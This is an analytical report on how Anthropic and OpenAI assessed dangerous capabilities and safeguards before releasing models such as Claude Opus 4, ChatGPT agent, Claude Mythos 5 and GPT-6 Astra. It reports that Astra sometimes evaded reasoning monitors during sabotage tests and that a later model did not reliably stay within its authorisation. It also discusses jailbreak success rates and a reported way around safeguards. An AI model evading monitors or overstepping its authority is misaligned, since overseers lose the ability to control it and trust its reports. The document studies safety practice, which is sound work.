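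A month without a working jailbreak doesn't show that the safeguards can't fail. At the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to have their account limited in this way.

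The developer also has to switch the safeguards on. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Even a thorough attempt to break the filters would not have revealed this, because it would have tested them only where they were on.

Filters give no protection if someone steals the model. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls against theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. Because the model is a very large file, this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. These controls mainly target criminals and other non-state attackers, so a safeguard claim that holds for ordinary users may not hold for a foreign intelligence service.

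A more capable model can also weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies partly on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can halt a task. But OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors during certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Still, developers have to retest safeguards for each new model. In November, OpenAI changed what the GPT-6.2 models would refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak, according to a passage that thezvi quotes.

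### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released two models of the same generation, Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 with only the basic ones.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to get weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and it was better at using tools. Some of the outside experts who tested it said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had improved as well, but Anthropic judged its gains too modest to bring it near the threshold.

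Under Anthropic's policy at the time, an unclear result was enough to require the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, but releasing Sonnet 4 without them required a finding that it fell well short of the capability threshold. The weapons-planning trial supported that finding only ambiguously, so the decision on Sonnet 4 depended more on the other tests and the experts' impressions.

Anthropic began work on the safeguards before it had these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready and to start learning how to run them. This made caution much easier, because the filters already existed when the unclear results arrived. The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will use safeguards it has already built, but weaker evidence that it would hold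 back a model while it built them.

Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them, but it later extended them to other models.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI says it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

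The test results were mixed. With its safeguards off, the model scored no higher than earlier models on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It beat OpenAI's earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but fell short of the median expert, who scored 42%. Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with it and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but found that it made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

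SecureBio gave the agent ten questions that required a wide search of the scientific literature and that o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio chose questions that suited a model with good search tools. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too. During some other tests, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's, but they are poor evidence of what it could do at its best.

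OpenAI justified its caution by pointing out that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that each new one had improved a little. It argued that improvements that each look minor can together take a model past a threshold. This is a good argument, but OpenAI gave no rule for deciding when the improvements had added up to enough, so the timing was a matter of judgement.

OpenAI released the agent with the safeguards meant for a model rated High. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without waiting for definitive evidence of risk.

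### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, in June 2026. The company concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for its earlier models.

Some of the evidence supported that conclusion. The model was weak at generating new ideas and recovering from critical errors. Chemists who tested it found that it made arithmetic mistakes. It also stated invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up, so users had to recalculate them to know which to trust.

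The strongest evidence on the other side came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

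Six teams are too few to establish Anthropic's interpretation. The result is consistent with it, but if all six teams were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how much better than the generalists the specialists would have done without it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, but this is an informed guess because Anthropic did not run that comparison.

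Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and improve their chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. So it added protections against this threat even though it had judged the model below the threshold. Fable 5, the version for general use, got new filters that pass requests about advanced biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began a programme that let vetted scientists apply to use the full model for biology.

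In its February Risk Report, the only protection Anthropic listed specifically against new weapons was continued monitoring of what its models could do. The argument that the risk was low therefore depended almost entirely on its verdict on their capabilities. By June, the safeguards supported part of the argument, so a mistaken verdict would have mattered less. Anthropic says that when safeguards already keep a risk low, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

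That approach works only for the routes the safeguards cover. Anthropic kept its existing level of security and admitted that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. It didn't think states were making this a priority. If the CB-2 verdict was wrong, the mistake would matter most when someone used the model without its safeguards.

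Commercial pressure also made the safeguards stricter. Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Scientists with harmless questions bore much of the burden.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It then paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger network protection. It also began monitoring the model during training and evaluation.

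OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, after seeing working attacks. It had also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the biggest run on 28 August. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in during the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the capability finding.

Before the release, OpenAI tested its safeguards separately against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself. In one test of the model's own actions, an automatic reviewer blocked an action Astra attempted, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol.

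OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its products had at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, the products had protections that the company's own test agents lacked. Evidence about a product's safeguards therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe in the laboratory.

After the release, OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the first small group of testers to more defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, it accepted more false alarms at launch so it could release the model with safeguards it trusted.

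### Why the verdicts did not stop a release

The table compares the decisions, with Sonnet 4 included because it came out of the same process as Opus 4.

| Model | Capability verdict | Reason for stronger safeguards | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Threshold not ruled out | Precaution | Went ahead with new filters |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the threshold | None added | Went ahead with basic safeguards |
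| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Precaution | Went ahead with the safeguards for High |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2, with doubts | Precaution | Broad filters for the public, vetted access to the full model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out, then reached | Precaution at first, then proof | Delayed for weeks, with the strongest abilities restricted |

Companies based their judgments about the capabilities of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Mythos 5 on precaution, and the first controls on Astra were also precautionary. None of these judgments stopped a release. This is consistent with the companies' rules, under which the final decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, as judged by the company that wants to sell the model.

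These cases can't show how often a verdict stops a release. Developers generally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model they hold back might leave no public record. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a model more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work or may consider it too dangerous to release. The first explanation would not involve a capability verdict.

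The effect of commercial need is harder to see, because a system card gives the safety case for a release but not the commercial case. Anthropic makes part of the commercial case openly in its February report, which says that its releases pass a cost-benefit test for society because they keep the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. That may be true, but it applies to nearly every release, so it is little help in deciding which ones to hold back.

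A developer can also make a release look safer by comparing it with rival models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. An attacker needs only one of them, so withdrawing any single model would not reduce the risk. Each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the five models together create all of it. Anthropic's Risk Reports address this with two assessments, one of the risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers, and one of the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

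### Releases halted for other reasons

The Mythos 5 system card said that Anthropic's cyber safeguards were extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. Three days after the card appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to turn the models off for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a way around the safeguards.

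If the safeguards failed, Anthropic's own account of what the model could do was a reason to worry, so the government did not have to dispute it. But because the letter gave no details, outsiders could not judge how serious the weakness was.

The government then let a small group use Mythos 5 again while keeping Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use it, and that restriction was itself a safeguard. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on its filters. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6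 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. This finding concerns the model's propensity rather than its capability. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that had reached High for AI self-improvement.

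Misbehaviour by a model may be harder to contain than misuse by people, because a filter can block a malicious request, but a model may exceed its authority during a legitimate task. A model that can't break into computer systems does less damage when it oversteps, so the better a model is at hacking, the stronger the evidence of good conduct a developer should require before releasing it.

### Outside reviews of the companies' reasoning

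An outside tester can measure what a model does without checking whether the developer drew the right conclusion. For part of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR checked Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

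Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of ten people, nine "no" answers and a blank are nearly as informative as ten "no" answers, unless the tenth person would have said "yes". In that case, the result would have looked unanimous even though one person disagreed, perhaps the person who had found the best way to use the model.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but someone reading the report in February did not yet have good enough reason to believe it.

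METR also wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It recommended that people read the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. METR asked Anthropic for larger surveys with more detailed answer choices, and for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

Reviewers can check this kind of reasoning only if they can see unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material METR received for an earlier review of Anthropic's work, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. SecureBio has also reviewed unpublished biological evidence for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

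External reviews still depend largely on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps govern the company, can demand an external review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic applied its reworded threshold for new weapons. A reviewer could have checked whether any model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

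### Legal duties to assess

Some governments now require part of this evidence by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new models, and to describe how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026.

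A company's voluntary risk report may be separate from the documents the law requires. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its risk reports and addresses the legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A difference between a risk report and a legal filing may therefore reflect different definitions rather than a change in the company's assessment.
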